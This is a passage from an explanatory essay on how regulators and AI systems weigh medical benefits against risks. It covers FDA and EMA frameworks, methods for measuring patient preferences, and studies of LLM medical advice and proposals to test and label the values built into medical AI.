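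| Risk and risk management | 20 more major bleeds per 1,000 patients a year; few patients over 80 in the trial | The risk is serious, but a warning on the label would help |

The two columns separate the trial's findings from the reviewer's interpretation of them. The reviewer compares strokes with bleeds only in the overall conclusion, which is where the FDA's list of points to consider under each heading places the "relative importance" of benefits and risks. The FDA's drug reviewers have used the framework since 2015, and the agency publishes its reviews of approved drugs, so outsiders can read the reasoning.

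The FDA considers a description in words adequate in many cases. If the trade-off is complex or the uncertainty large, a company can submit a further analysis, which may combine benefits and risks in one measure and draw on surveys of patients' preferences. The agency advises companies to set the method in advance to reduce bias, and wants to be able to check every assumption. It also warns that such an analysis cannot make up for trials that failed to study a drug's risks properly. The results may inform the FDA's decision but do not determine it. The ticagrelor review, in which the agency's own staff set weights, was unusual.

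These rules have changed little since. In March 2026, the FDA still listed as current both the 2023 guidance and its *M4E(R2): The CTD* (2017), which covers how companies present evidence in applications. M4E(R2) comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. A newer ICH draft, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, covers surveys that can estimate numerically how much patients care about each effect of a drug. Regulators may consider these estimates alongside the trial results, but the draft contains no formula for combining them. The final version should appear in 2027, according to ISPOR's *ICH E22*, the notice for a conference panel on the draft.

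### The European version

European regulators once gave very little explanation for their decisions. *EMA experience on the use of the B/R to the effect table* (Kouroumalis, 2017) quotes the 1995 opinion on the cancer drug docetaxel, in which committee members agreed that the clinical data supported approval but gave almost no reasoning. In 2009, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) started a project to make its assessments more consistent, more transparent and "easier to audit" (EMA, *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines*, 2014).

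The project adapted a general guide to decision making called PrOACT-URL, whose name comes from its eight headings. The European Medicines Agency's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) explains what assessors do under each:

1. Problem: describe the drug, the disease and the decision.
2. Objectives: choose the favourable and unfavourable effects that matter.
3. Alternatives: list the options, such as approving, refusing or restricting the drug.
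4. Consequences: set out how each option performs on each effect.
5. Trade-offs: judge whether the favourable effects outweigh the unfavourable ones, and explain why.
6. Uncertainty: consider how doubts about the evidence change that balance.
7. Risk tolerance: decide how much risk is acceptable for this drug, for example because patients have no other treatment.
8. Linked decisions: check the decision against similar ones in the past.

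The fourth step produces an effects table. Each row describes an effect that could change the decision and gives its definition, unit of measurement, result for each option and remaining uncertainties. The project team made a sample table for vandetanib, a drug for thyroid cancer that surgeons cannot remove. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 30.5 months with the drug and 19.3 months with a placebo. Severe diarrhoea affected 10.8% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo, and serious disturbances of the heart's electrical rhythm affected 13.4% and 1.0%. The team noted that the main trial was short compared with how long patients would take the drug, so further heart problems could appear later.

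The effects table gives a reader all this in a few lines, but it doesn't specify how many extra months without progression would justify one more case of a dangerous heart rhythm. Kouroumalis (2019) shows that in the EMA's template, assessors discuss the importance of the effects and the balance between them after the table. Pignatti, in *EMA benefit/risk project*, described the project's aim as a switch from "implicit" to "explicit" decision making. The table achieves this for the evidence, but assessors can still leave their weights implicit.

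The EMA could have required numerical weights. Teams of four to six assessors tried multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) on five drugs then under review, and each team finished a model in less than a working day. On average, participants rated the modelling above their usual process on all 20 questions, including whether it made trade-offs explicit. The project team recommended a full MCDA for difficult or contentious cases. But Goldberg (2022), in *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, reports that doubts remained about how best to use MCDA and communicate its results, and that the EMA accepts such models without requiring them.

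Those ratings support the case for numerical weights, but less than they seem to, because the participants were comparing MCDA with the process that existed before the effects table. They may have liked the structure more than the weights.

### Why stop short of numbers?

Numerical weights add little when the benefits are large and the risks small, as Smith and colleagues noted. At a yearly stroke risk of 10%, the stroke drug would prevent 60 strokes for every 20 major bleeds it caused, so anyone who thinks a stroke is at least a third as bad as a bleed would approve it. CIOMS's *Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025), a report by experts from regulators, companies and universities, treats quantitative analysis as optional and recommends it mainly when the balance is close or very uncertain. Even then, the report describes the final decision as "a judgement call".

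Regulators also argue that each case is different. The FDA tolerates more risk from a drug for a serious disease that has no other treatment than from a preventive drug for healthy people, so a fixed list of weights would not suit both. That is a good objection to a fixed list, but swing weighting sets new weights for each case. Often the weights don't need to change. Suppose the patients at 2% risk could already take an older drug that prevents half their strokes and causes no bleeding. The new drug would prevent only two more strokes per 1,000 patients and still cause 20 bleeds, so only someone who considered one stroke worse than ten bleeds would prefer it. The older drug could therefore reverse the decision even if everyone's values stayed the same.

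The argument from uncertainty is harder to answer. A trial gives a margin of error for the number of strokes prevented, but not for a harm nobody has seen or for how the drug will work in patients the trial excluded. The EMA project's sample table for belimumab, a lupus drug, has a row for possible tumours and rare infections. Most rows contain measured results, but this one contains a judged score from 100 (best) to 0 (worst). Placebo scored 100, the lower dose 90 and the higher dose 0. These scores don't show how likely anyone thought the harms were, and the team gave the row no weight in one of its graphs. The note beside the scores, that the drug's mechanism could make infections more likely, is more informative.

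Some statisticians would still put numbers on such doubts. At an FDA workshop in 2014, experts discussed systematically asking specialists for their estimates and using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new data (Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy, 2020). But an assessor who has no idea how common a rare infection will be can still say how many strokes would be as bad as one such infection, because weights express values rather than probabilities. So although uncertain evidence is a good reason to distrust a precise total, it is a much weaker reason to leave the weights unstated.

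A single score based on the average of different people's weights can also hide their disagreement. Goldberg reports a related concern that a model's assumptions would obscure a regulator's thinking. But a committee that agrees on one paragraph of reasons can hide disagreement too. Under either method, committees can avoid the problem by publishing the minority's view.

### Two reviewers, one effects table

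IMI PROTECT concluded in a review that written frameworks offer little more than common sense, applied systematically. That is still useful because it stops people from overlooking a side effect or ignoring a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't help much when people agree on the evidence. Here is an effects table for the stroke drug, again for 1,000 patients with a yearly stroke risk of 2%.

| Effect | Unit | No drug | Drug | Uncertainties |
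|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | per 1,000 patients a year | 20 | 8 | One trial, lasting two years |
| Major bleeds caused by the drug | per 1,000 patients a year | 0 | 20 | Few patients over 80 |

Two imaginary reviewers, Adams and Baker, accept every entry in the table. Adams recommends approval because strokes often cause permanent disability and most patients recover from a major bleed. Baker recommends refusal because the drug would cause more serious events than it prevents. Both reasons are sensible and consistent with the table. Adams counts a stroke as two bleeds, so the benefit is worth 24 bleeds and exceeds the harm of 20. Baker counts a stroke as one bleed, so the benefit is worth only 12. Neither has written down how many bleeds a stroke counts for, so they could argue about the trial for weeks without finding out that they disagree about this.

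An outsider can partly infer the weight from Adams's decisions. Approving the drug at 2% risk implies that Adams counts a stroke as at least 1.67 bleeds. If Adams then refuses it for patients at 1.5% risk, where it would prevent nine strokes and cause 20 bleeds, the weight can be no more than 2.22. Each further decision may narrow the range. In the last step of PrOACT-URL, assessors look back at similar decisions, and they could catch inconsistent weights in this way.

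As with any weight inferred from decisions, the calculation fails if a reviewer privately discounts the evidence. Baker's refusal might then reflect doubt about the trial rather than a different view of strokes. Assessors who follow PrOACT-URL closely would reveal such doubt, because they judge the balance first and then explain how far uncertainty changes it. In the FDA's framework, reviewers discuss the balance and the uncertainty in the same concluding section.

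Baker could clear up the confusion by writing, "I would approve this drug if it prevented more strokes than it caused major bleeds." That sentence states a weight without scores or software. In practice, assessors often write less than this. The EMA slides that quote the docetaxel opinion list common faults in real assessments, including describing the data instead of the decision.

### When an AI system writes the reasons

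An LLM could fill in an effects table from a trial report, and a reader could check each figure against the report, so an invented number or a missing side effect would be fairly easy to find. But the weighting would be as hard to check as Adams's or Baker's, because a model can write a balanced account of both sides whichever option it recommends.

Written reasons are also a weaker safeguard for a chatbot than for the FDA. Companies, doctors and advisory committees study the FDA's reasons and can object to them. A chatbot gives each set of reasons to one person, who may not know enough to challenge them. Unless an auditor collects the answers, nobody sees whether the chatbot weighed strokes against bleeds the same way for the next person.

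A model's overall judgement can be checked against published judgements about the same treatments. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, grades screening tests, preventive drugs and counselling by the size of their net benefit and how certain that benefit is. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, tested 35 LLMs against all 142 of the panel's recommendations. For each recommendation, an LLM wrote a question from a suitable patient, such as a 70-year-old man with a history of smoking who asks about screening for a swollen aorta. Another LLM then judged whether each answer matched the panel's advice. The results below include only answers on which two rounds of judging agreed.

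| Grade | The panel's judgement | Recommendations | Answers that matched, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Substantial net benefit, with high certainty | 14 | 93% |
| B | Moderate net benefit, or a larger one that is less certain | 40 | 84% |
| C | Small net benefit; offer it selectively, depending on the patient | 8 | 95% |
| D | No net benefit, or more harm than benefit | 22 | 83% |
| I | Too little evidence to weigh benefit against harm | 58 | 41% |

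The best model matched 67% of the recommendations in 2025 and 88% in 2026, when the best was Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 reached 96% when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

When the model's conclusion matches the panel's, the model may just be repeating the panel's public recommendation. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 cited the panel's A grade when it answered a question about syphilis screening in pregnancy. Repeating the panel's judgement may be exactly what a patient needs, but it provides little evidence of how the model would weigh benefit against harm for a new treatment that no panel has graded.

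The high score for grade C is probably misleading. In 2026, the judging model classed 85% of answers as equivocal or as sending the user elsewhere for more information. A cautious answer that leaves the choice to doctor and patient resembles a C recommendation, even if it involved no assessment of whether the benefit was small. The questions encouraged this caution because the imaginary patients promised to treat the advice as hypothetical. Without that promise, 51% of answers were equivocal, and the share that matched the panel hardly changed.

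Models did worst where the panel had declined to weigh benefit against harm. In some of those mismatches, the model may have recommended for or against a service without enough evidence. In others, it may have answered vaguely and never mentioned the lack of evidence. Recommending without enough evidence is the worse mistake, because the patient receives a judgement that the panel thought nobody could yet make.

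Johnson and Gaissmaier also asked the models to grade each service on the panel's scale. The ten models tested in 2026 gave the right letter 80% of the time, compared with 68% for their ordinary advice, and the best two reached 94%. The 80% and 68% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts identical letters and the second relies on an LLM's reading of a long answer. Still, a model that has to choose a letter cannot hedge and must commit to an overall judgment, as an FDA reviewer must when writing a conclusion. But the letter doesn't show the weights behind it. Two models could both give a cancer screening test a B even if one would accept 50 false alarms to find a cancer early and the other would accept 200.

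## The case for letting each patient set the weights

One person offered a cancer screening test might accept 50 false alarms to find one cancer early but not 200, while another might accept 200. Some ethicists conclude that patients should set the weights themselves. On this view, an AI system that applies the same weights to everyone will give some people the wrong advice even if its predictions are perfect.

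### Why one weighting does not suit everyone

McDougall (2019) makes this argument in *Computer knows best?* about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Watson read a patient's records and sorted the possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. It ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back. McDougall objects that many patients want something other than the longest possible survival, and that a ranked list makes a value judgement look like a calculation.

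Suppose one treatment gives an average of 30 months with constant nausea and another gives 24 months with few side effects. Watson's method would rank the first higher. A patient who considers a month with nausea worth 70% of a month without it would value the first treatment at 21 good months and should prefer the second. A patient who puts the figure at 90% would value it at 27 and should prefer the first.

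IBM could reply that Watson only advised, and that patients and doctors could discuss the list and choose a lower-ranked option. McDougall answers that by then the patient is reacting to somebody else's priorities, and wants "value-flexible" systems in which the patient's goals determine the ranking from the start. That seems like the right design, though how much harm a fixed ranking does depends on how often patients and doctors depart from it.

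With the invented stroke drug, a fixed weight can harm patients who weigh strokes and bleeds differently from the developers. Suppose software recommends the drug at a yearly stroke risk of 2% because its developers counted one stroke as two major bleeds. Among 1,000 patients who consider a stroke and a major bleed equally bad, the drug prevents 12 strokes and causes 20 bleeds, a net harm equivalent to eight bleeds. If the developers had counted a stroke as one bleed, the software would have withheld the drug, and every 1,000 patients who count a stroke as three bleeds would have missed a net benefit equivalent to preventing 16 bleeds. Personal weights matter most when a patient is close to the treatment threshold. At a yearly stroke risk of 10%, both groups would want the drug, and a fixed weight would do no harm.

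Philosophers have made a similar case about breast cancer screening, where software estimates the probability of cancer from a scan. The developer can build in one threshold for calling women back, or show the probability and let each woman and her doctor decide. The software could also combine the probability with her answers to a questionnaire, much as a financial adviser asks clients how much risk they will accept. If the probability is 5%, a woman who thinks a missed cancer is 50 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy should have the biopsy, and one who thinks it is ten times worse should not. Some women will have no view or won't want to give one, so the software would still need a default.

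### One boy, three letters

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, about the 14-year-old who might take growth hormone. They described the same boy in three separate sessions but gave the model a different role in each. Asked to write to the boy's insurer as his endocrinologist, GPT-4 strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it refused to pay because the records did not show a clear medical need. As the boy's parents, it told him that his hormone levels were normal and that treatment could bring unnecessary health risks.

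Yu and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable but ask whose values a model should adopt. An insurer can instruct a model as easily as a patient can, and a patient who sees only the advice may not know that someone else has instructed the model.

The three letters are weak evidence of how GPT-4 weighs benefit against harm, because two of the prompts dictated the conclusion. One had GPT-4 write as an endocrinologist seeking approval, and the other as parents discouraging their son. The insurer's prompt left the conclusion open, but the role still suggested one.

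GPT-4 also interpreted the same evidence differently from letter to letter. The boy's bones had the maturity of a 15-year-old's. Writing as the endocrinologist, GPT-4 took this to mean that little time was left for treatment to work, but as the insurer, it took this as a sign that his growth was on course. Changing the values should not change the forecast of the boy's height. A system that adapts to patients properly would keep one estimate of the height gained and the chance of side effects, and change only how much each one counts. An auditor could check this by asking for the estimates under each role and comparing them.

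A role is also a poor substitute for a weight, because "parent" does not specify how many injections a centimetre is worth, and the boy's own parents might disagree about it. The boy could say that he would accept two years of daily injections for two centimetres but not for one. The model would then have a definite trade-off to apply, although it may still fail to apply it.

### How researchers measure a patient's weights

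The simplest method is a rating scale. A patient marks how good or bad a state of health would be on a line from death to perfect health. This takes seconds, but it doesn't make the patient give up one thing for another, and it leaves out the uncertainty in most medical decisions.

In a time trade-off, the patient imagines giving up years of life in exchange for good health. An interviewer might ask a man to imagine living for ten years with the effects of a disabling stroke, then ask how many years in good health would be just as good. If he says seven, the utility of life after the stroke is 7/10, or 0.7.

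A standard gamble makes the patient risk death instead. The man can have the ten years after a stroke for certain, or take a gamble with probability p of ten healthy years and probability 1 − p of dying at once. The interviewer changes p until he can't choose between them. If perfect health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the gamble is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the utility of life after the stroke equals p at that point. Someone who is frightened of immediate death will demand good odds, perhaps 85%, which gives a utility of 0.85. The same man has now lost 0.3 by one method and 0.15 by the other. A calculation that used the first figure would count the stroke as twice as bad. Neither answer is a mistake, since the two questions ask him to give up different things.

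These methods value states of health, so a doctor comparing a stroke with a bleed must also consider how long the effects of each last. Other surveys ask about the events directly. For *Participant Engagement and Preference Study for Clinical Outcomes Associated With Atrial Fibrillation*, Reed, Harrington and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,028 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Each person saw ten sets of four events and picked the most and least serious in each set. The table gives some of the resulting weights and the number of major bleeds each is equivalent to.

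| Event | Weight (death = 1) | Equivalent in major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disabling stroke | 0.83 | 1.57 |
| Major bleeding | 0.53 | 1 |
| Heart attack followed by heart failure | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Moderate stroke | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Minor stroke | 0.04 | 0.08 |

With these weights, the invented drug would not be worthwhile at a yearly stroke risk of 2%, even if every stroke it prevented were disabling. Preventing 12 such strokes would be worth about 19 bleeds, and the drug causes 20. If the strokes were moderate, the yearly risk would have to exceed 6.3% for the drug to be worthwhile. Adams, the imaginary reviewer who counted a stroke as two bleeds, would have approved a drug that these patients, on average, would turn down.

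Reed and colleagues found the same order of seriousness across age, sex and race, but the relative weights differed by sex and race. *Patient-centered evaluation of anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation* later applied the survey's average weights to the records of 58,634 people in four trials of blood thinners. The results then reflect what patients care about instead of what experts assume, but every patient still gets the same weights.

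### Weights from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, patients choose repeatedly between treatments that differ in several ways, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain their choices. Wang, Lu and colleagues used one in China, Taiwan and South Korea for *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*. Patients would accept a higher risk of non-disabling events in return for a lower risk of death or disability, but their preferences about how to take the treatment varied.

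One of the most common models is the conditional logit, according to *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), a task force report on good research practice. It gives each option a value, V. If the options differ only in strokes and major bleeds per 1,000 patients, then

V = −(a × strokes) − (b × bleeds),

where a and b are coefficients estimated from the choices. The probability that a patient chooses the drug is

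P(drug) = e^V(drug) / (e^V(drug) + e^V(no drug)).

Suppose a is 0.12 and b is 0.06. For patients at 2% risk, taking the drug results in 8 strokes and 20 bleeds, for a value of −2.16. Not taking it results in 20 strokes and no bleeds, for a value of −2.40. The difference is 0.24, so the formula predicts that patients will choose the drug 56% of the time.

The coefficients mean little separately, but their ratio is the exchange rate between strokes and bleeds. One more stroke lowers V by a, and k fewer bleeds raise it by k × b. The two changes cancel out when k = a/b, which here is 2. One stroke therefore counts as much as two bleeds, which is the weight w used for the invented drug.

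The ratio can also stay the same when patients are somewhat careless. If they paid less attention and both coefficients fell by half, the model would predict that they would choose the drug only 53% of the time, but the ratio would still be 2. It is a bigger problem if patients ignore an attribute such as bleeding altogether, because its coefficient will be close to zero and researchers may not be able to tell whether patients don't care about bleeding or skipped that line to save effort.

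ICH's draft guideline on patient preference studies recommends checks for this and for illogical answers, such as choosing an option that is worse in every respect. It also advises against applying the results outside the range the survey covered. If patients chose between treatments that caused 5 to 20 bleeds, their answers are a poor guide to a drug that causes 60.

Most of these studies estimate weights for a group. A patient advised on the basis of those weights may disagree with them, so Yu and colleagues see a problem for individual autonomy even when the survey was done well.

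### Decision curve analysis

A hospital can find out whether a tool would help patients with different weights without measuring anybody's weights. Decision curve analysis takes net benefit, the score that Vickers and colleagues used for the prostate cancer test, and plots it as a curve across every plausible threshold. For n patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives, the net benefit at threshold p is

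TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose software flags 300 of 1,000 patients for a further test, and 80 of them have the disease. The other 220 are false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.22/9 = 0.056. At 30%, it is 0.08 − 0.22 × 0.3/0.7 = −0.014, so it would be better to test nobody.

Comparing the alerts with testing everyone also requires the number of cases the software missed. The figures below assume it missed 20. Testing nobody always scores zero.

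| Threshold | One missed case counts as | Net benefit of following the alerts | Net benefit of testing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 false alarms | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | 0.056 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 false alarms | 0.025 | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.3 false alarms | −0.014 | −0.286 |

Of the 300 flagged patients, 80 (about 27%) have the disease, so anyone whose threshold is higher than that should ignore an alert. Of the 700 patients without an alert, 20 (2.9%) have the disease, so anyone whose threshold is lower than that should have the test regardless. The alerts are useful to everyone with a threshold between 2.9% and 27%, which covers a wide range of opinions about missed cases and false alarms.

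A single accuracy figure would not show this range. If most of a hospital's patients have thresholds between 5% and 20%, the hospital can use the software without deciding whose threshold is right. But the curve doesn't show how many patients have each threshold, and it can't be used to advise a patient who doesn't know their own.

The software in this example gives the same alerts to everyone. If it showed each patient's probability instead, a patient with a 30% threshold could have the test only if their own risk was above 30%. As long as the probabilities were accurate, this would do at least as well, on average, as testing everyone or nobody, whatever the threshold. This is a strong practical reason to show patients and doctors the probability.

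### Time and framing

Measuring each patient's utilities takes a long time, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Health researchers often send questionnaires to a random sample of the population instead and use the average, but the average may not match a particular patient's values, which is the problem individual weights were meant to solve.

For many decisions, though, one question is enough. At a yearly stroke risk of 2%, the software only needs to ask whether the patient would accept the stroke drug's trade-off of five major bleeds for every three strokes avoided. A patient who counts a stroke as 2 bleeds and one who counts it as 20 would both say yes. At 10% risk, the question would be whether one bleed is acceptable to avoid three strokes, and few people would need long to answer. The software could ask only patients near the threshold.

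The wording of the question is harder to get right. The same drug can be described as cutting a patient's risk of stroke by 60%, lowering the risk from 2% to 0.8%, or raising the chance of a year without a stroke from 98% to 99.2%. All three descriptions are true, but a patient may find the first much more persuasive than the last. ICH's draft lists other sources of bias, including the order of the questions, a suggested reference value, and a tendency to simplify percentages into "low" and "high".

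If patients' answers depend on the wording of the question, patients may not have stable weights. That is a serious objection to treating a utility of 0.7 as a fact about someone. It is a weaker argument for fixed weights, because those also come from people who answered a question in a particular form. The FDA reviewers who set weights for ticagrelor were also susceptible to framing.

One precaution is to ask the question in two ways and see whether the recommendation changes. The framing is harmless for this decision if the recommendation stays the same, but if it changes, the patient is close to the threshold and should probably talk it over with a doctor. This check matters more for a chatbot than for a survey, because a chatbot both words the question and gives the advice, so it could steer a patient towards a treatment and then present it as the patient's own choice.

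### When a regulator has to decide for everyone

The FDA acknowledges that its judgement about a whole population can conflict with what an individual patient and their doctor would decide. It may refuse a drug because the serious harms expected across the population outweigh the benefits, even if some patients would accept the risk. According to its guidance, it may do so when the benefits are small or vary a lot from person to person, and when serious, irreversible harms are hard to predict or prevent. If the FDA can identify the patients likely to benefit most or be harmed least, it is more likely to approve the drug, with a label that helps patients and their doctors decide.

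Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 patients at 2% stroke risk consider a stroke as bad as three bleeds, and the other 600 consider it as bad as one. If only the 400 would take the drug, approving it helps them and harms nobody else. If doctors would prescribe it to all 1,000, 600 people would get a treatment they would have refused if someone had explained it properly. The case against approval therefore depends partly on how well doctors find out what their patients want. An AI system that did this reliably would weaken that case.

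Even if each patient's preferences could be measured perfectly, regulators would still have good reasons to limit the options, because some harms fall on other people. The FDA considers the spread of infection when it reviews vaccines, and misuse and accidental exposure when it reviews controlled substances such as opioids. A patient in severe pain may give no weight to the chance that a teenager will find the pills. Within the limits regulators set, patients still have good reasons to want their own weights used.

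### Can an LLM predict what a patient would choose?

An LLM that could work out a patient's weights from a little information could save most of the time it takes to measure them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with GPT-4. They created 50 synthetic patients from the answers that real people with a history of cancer had given in a discrete choice experiment. Each answered 48 questions about pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient.

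GPT-4 predicted 20 of a patient's answers from the other 28 and was right 70.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the number of answers GPT-4 was given. Its accuracy was 53% with five answers and 64% with ten, and improved little with more. It was more accurate when the treatments differed more obviously, so it was least reliable on close decisions, where a patient's own weights matter most.

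Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who cannot. The result is therefore interesting for unconscious patients, if a record of similar choices exists. For most other patients, getting three choices in ten wrong is hard to justify when the doctor could just ask. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

A much larger test used a more recent model but did not involve medical treatments. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), about 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other respects. The participants made nearly 30,000 choices, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.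 The model could not have copied the survey's results from its training data, since nobody had published them yet.

Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched a person's choice more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. No predictor could be right every time, because people who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time.

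Abdel Haq and colleagues also used ratios of coefficients to measure how much income people would give up for a longer life or for less hardship at work. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its exchange rates were within 50% of the human ones. When it reasoned first, they differed by 50% to 150%, even though its individual predictions were more accurate. A model can predict choices well and still get the weights wrong, which matters if a doctor wants to use those weights for a different decision.

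GPT-5.4 mostly seems to have learned what the majority wants. After allowing for random answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it matched the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. But on average 20% of people truly preferred the other life. The researchers then gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in a further test the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to money, work, risk and long life. Neither set of information meaningfully improved its predictions.

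This suggests that age and family situation are a poor basis for a medical chatbot to guess whether a patient belongs to the minority. Choices between actual treatments did help GPT-4 in the cancer study, but it needed about ten from a patient to reach 64%. A patient willing to answer ten questions could instead answer one about the decision at hand, such as whether avoiding three strokes is worth five major bleeds.

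## The case for testing AI systems and publishing their default values

Most people who ask a chatbot about a blood thinner will never tell it how many bleeds they would accept to avoid a stroke. The chatbot will advise them using its default weighting, the one a model applies when nobody has told it how to weigh benefit against risk. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and one of Yu's co-authors on the growth hormone paper, wants researchers to measure and publish these defaults.

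AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the abstract of a panel that Kohane moderated, argues that patients can reasonably assume a doctor is trying to maximise their utilities, but that an AI model may instead serve the preferences of a hospital or an insurer.

Developers could not list the weights an LLM gives to benefits and risks, because they never chose most of them. But anyone can give the model a case and record what it recommends. Regulators already judge drugs this way, and will approve a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials have measured its effects.

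### The Human Values Project

Kohane began with triage, the decision about which patient to treat first. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on simulated patients. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Kohane decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 pairs, and gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude the same choices. The models mostly agreed with Kohane on simple cases, but did so much less often when both patients needed urgent care. Claude was consistent when asked the same question again, while GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself.

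One doctor's decisions are a weak standard, since a model that disagreed with Kohane might have agreed with another doctor. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) therefore called for an international effort to collect decisions from professionals and lay people with very different backgrounds. The project's main study would record what people decide and what they think they ought to decide. The project also tests AI models, which Mount Sinai says is meant to measure how models behave by default and how far people can change that behaviour.

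Kohane described some early results in an interview, *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (Boles, 2026). The project asked doctors around the world about a woman with severe anorexia who refuses to eat but promises to eat tomorrow. Her blood tests look bad, but her heart rhythm is normal. Doctors split about evenly on whether to insert a feeding tube against her will, and so did the AI models. American doctors gave patients' autonomy more weight than doctors in East Asia, South America and Central Europe did. The models gave it less weight than American doctors did, and on average agreed more with doctors elsewhere. Without the number of doctors in each region, it is hard to say how reliable these differences are.

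The even split among models matters more because a hospital usually buys one model rather than consulting many. Kohane found that each model was consistent across dozens of cases, with some favouring autonomy and others favouring the patient's medical interests or fairness. If 1,000 women like this one each saw a different doctor, and 53% of doctors would insert the tube, about 530 women would get it. If every doctor instead followed one model that always gave the same answer, either all 1,000 would get it or none would.

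In May 2026, Kohane's group released VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 such dilemmas with a method for estimating a model's priorities from its answers, described by Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*

### The "Values In the Model" label

The proposal to publish such results comes from RAISE, short for Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare, a series of meetings of doctors, ethicists, developers and patient advocates. Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare* describes the first, which compared ways to regulate medical AI. The second took place in Portland, Maine, in September 2025, and according to the HMS Center for Bioethics at Harvard, its central task was to develop a way of testing the values of AI systems. The group's paper, *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, appeared in the journal *NEJM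 AI* in 2026. Kohane led it, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

The paper gives the hypothetical example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A hospital that earns money from each scan has an AI system that recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. An insurer's system recommends physiotherapy and waiting. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so neither looks like an error, and the patient cannot see that money influenced the advice.

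RAISE proposes attaching a "Values In the Model" label to each system. Developers would fill in part of it, disclosing, for example, that they had trained the system to favour more treatment or instructed it to keep costs down. Independent tests would supply the rest. The label would show whether the system tends to intervene or wait, and whether it puts a patient's autonomy above preventing harm.

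The label would also separate two kinds of values. Allocative values concern money and scarce resources, such as whether to save a scanner appointment for someone else. Individual-care values concern what is best for the patient, including how to trade a longer life against a more comfortable one. Either kind can lead to the same advice, since a system might advise against the MRI because scans are expensive or because a harmless finding could lead to needless back surgery. A tester could distinguish these reasons by repeating the case with a free scan and no waiting list. If the advice changed, cost or scarcity had influenced the first answer.

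RAISE proposes drawing the tests from a large library of short cases in which values conflict. Doctors from many specialties, patients, insurers, hospital managers, ethicists and public health experts would help to write and check the cases. Members of each group would then say what they would do in each case. The library would record how each group's answers divided, without marking any answer as correct. A label could then show, for example, that a system's choices usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients.

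The group considered learning the right values from hospital records but rejected the idea. Records show what doctors did, which partly reflects how hospitals get paid and how rushed the doctors were. A model trained on these records would learn the effects of those pressures along with the doctors' medical judgment.

But comparing a model with each group's majority hides how divided the group is. If doctors split 53 to 47 on every case and a model always sided with the 53%, its label would show perfect agreement with doctors, even though the average doctor would agree with the majority only 53% of the time. The label should also give the size of each majority.

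Words such as "conservative" could mislead too, because they can describe both a system that prescribes fewer blood thinners to avoid side effects and one that orders more scans to avoid missing illness. Publishing the trade-off itself would be more useful, for example that the system counts one stroke as being as bad as two major bleeds, or that it accepts nine needless biopsies to find one cancer. A doctor could compare either figure with a patient's own view.

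Nobody has agreed to run the scheme. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports RAISE's conclusion that no existing organisation combines the necessary expertise in AI, medicine and ethics. Whoever issues the labels should also not depend financially on the companies whose products they test. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir were among the sponsors of the 2025 meeting, and OpenAI paid for part of the work on VALUEPRISM, though that is no evidence that either result is biased.

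### What current rules require

NEJM AI's *What Values are in AI?* (2025), a summary of an interview with Kohane, states that no regulatory framework examines how models form their preferences. That is largely right, although one European requirement comes close to doing so.

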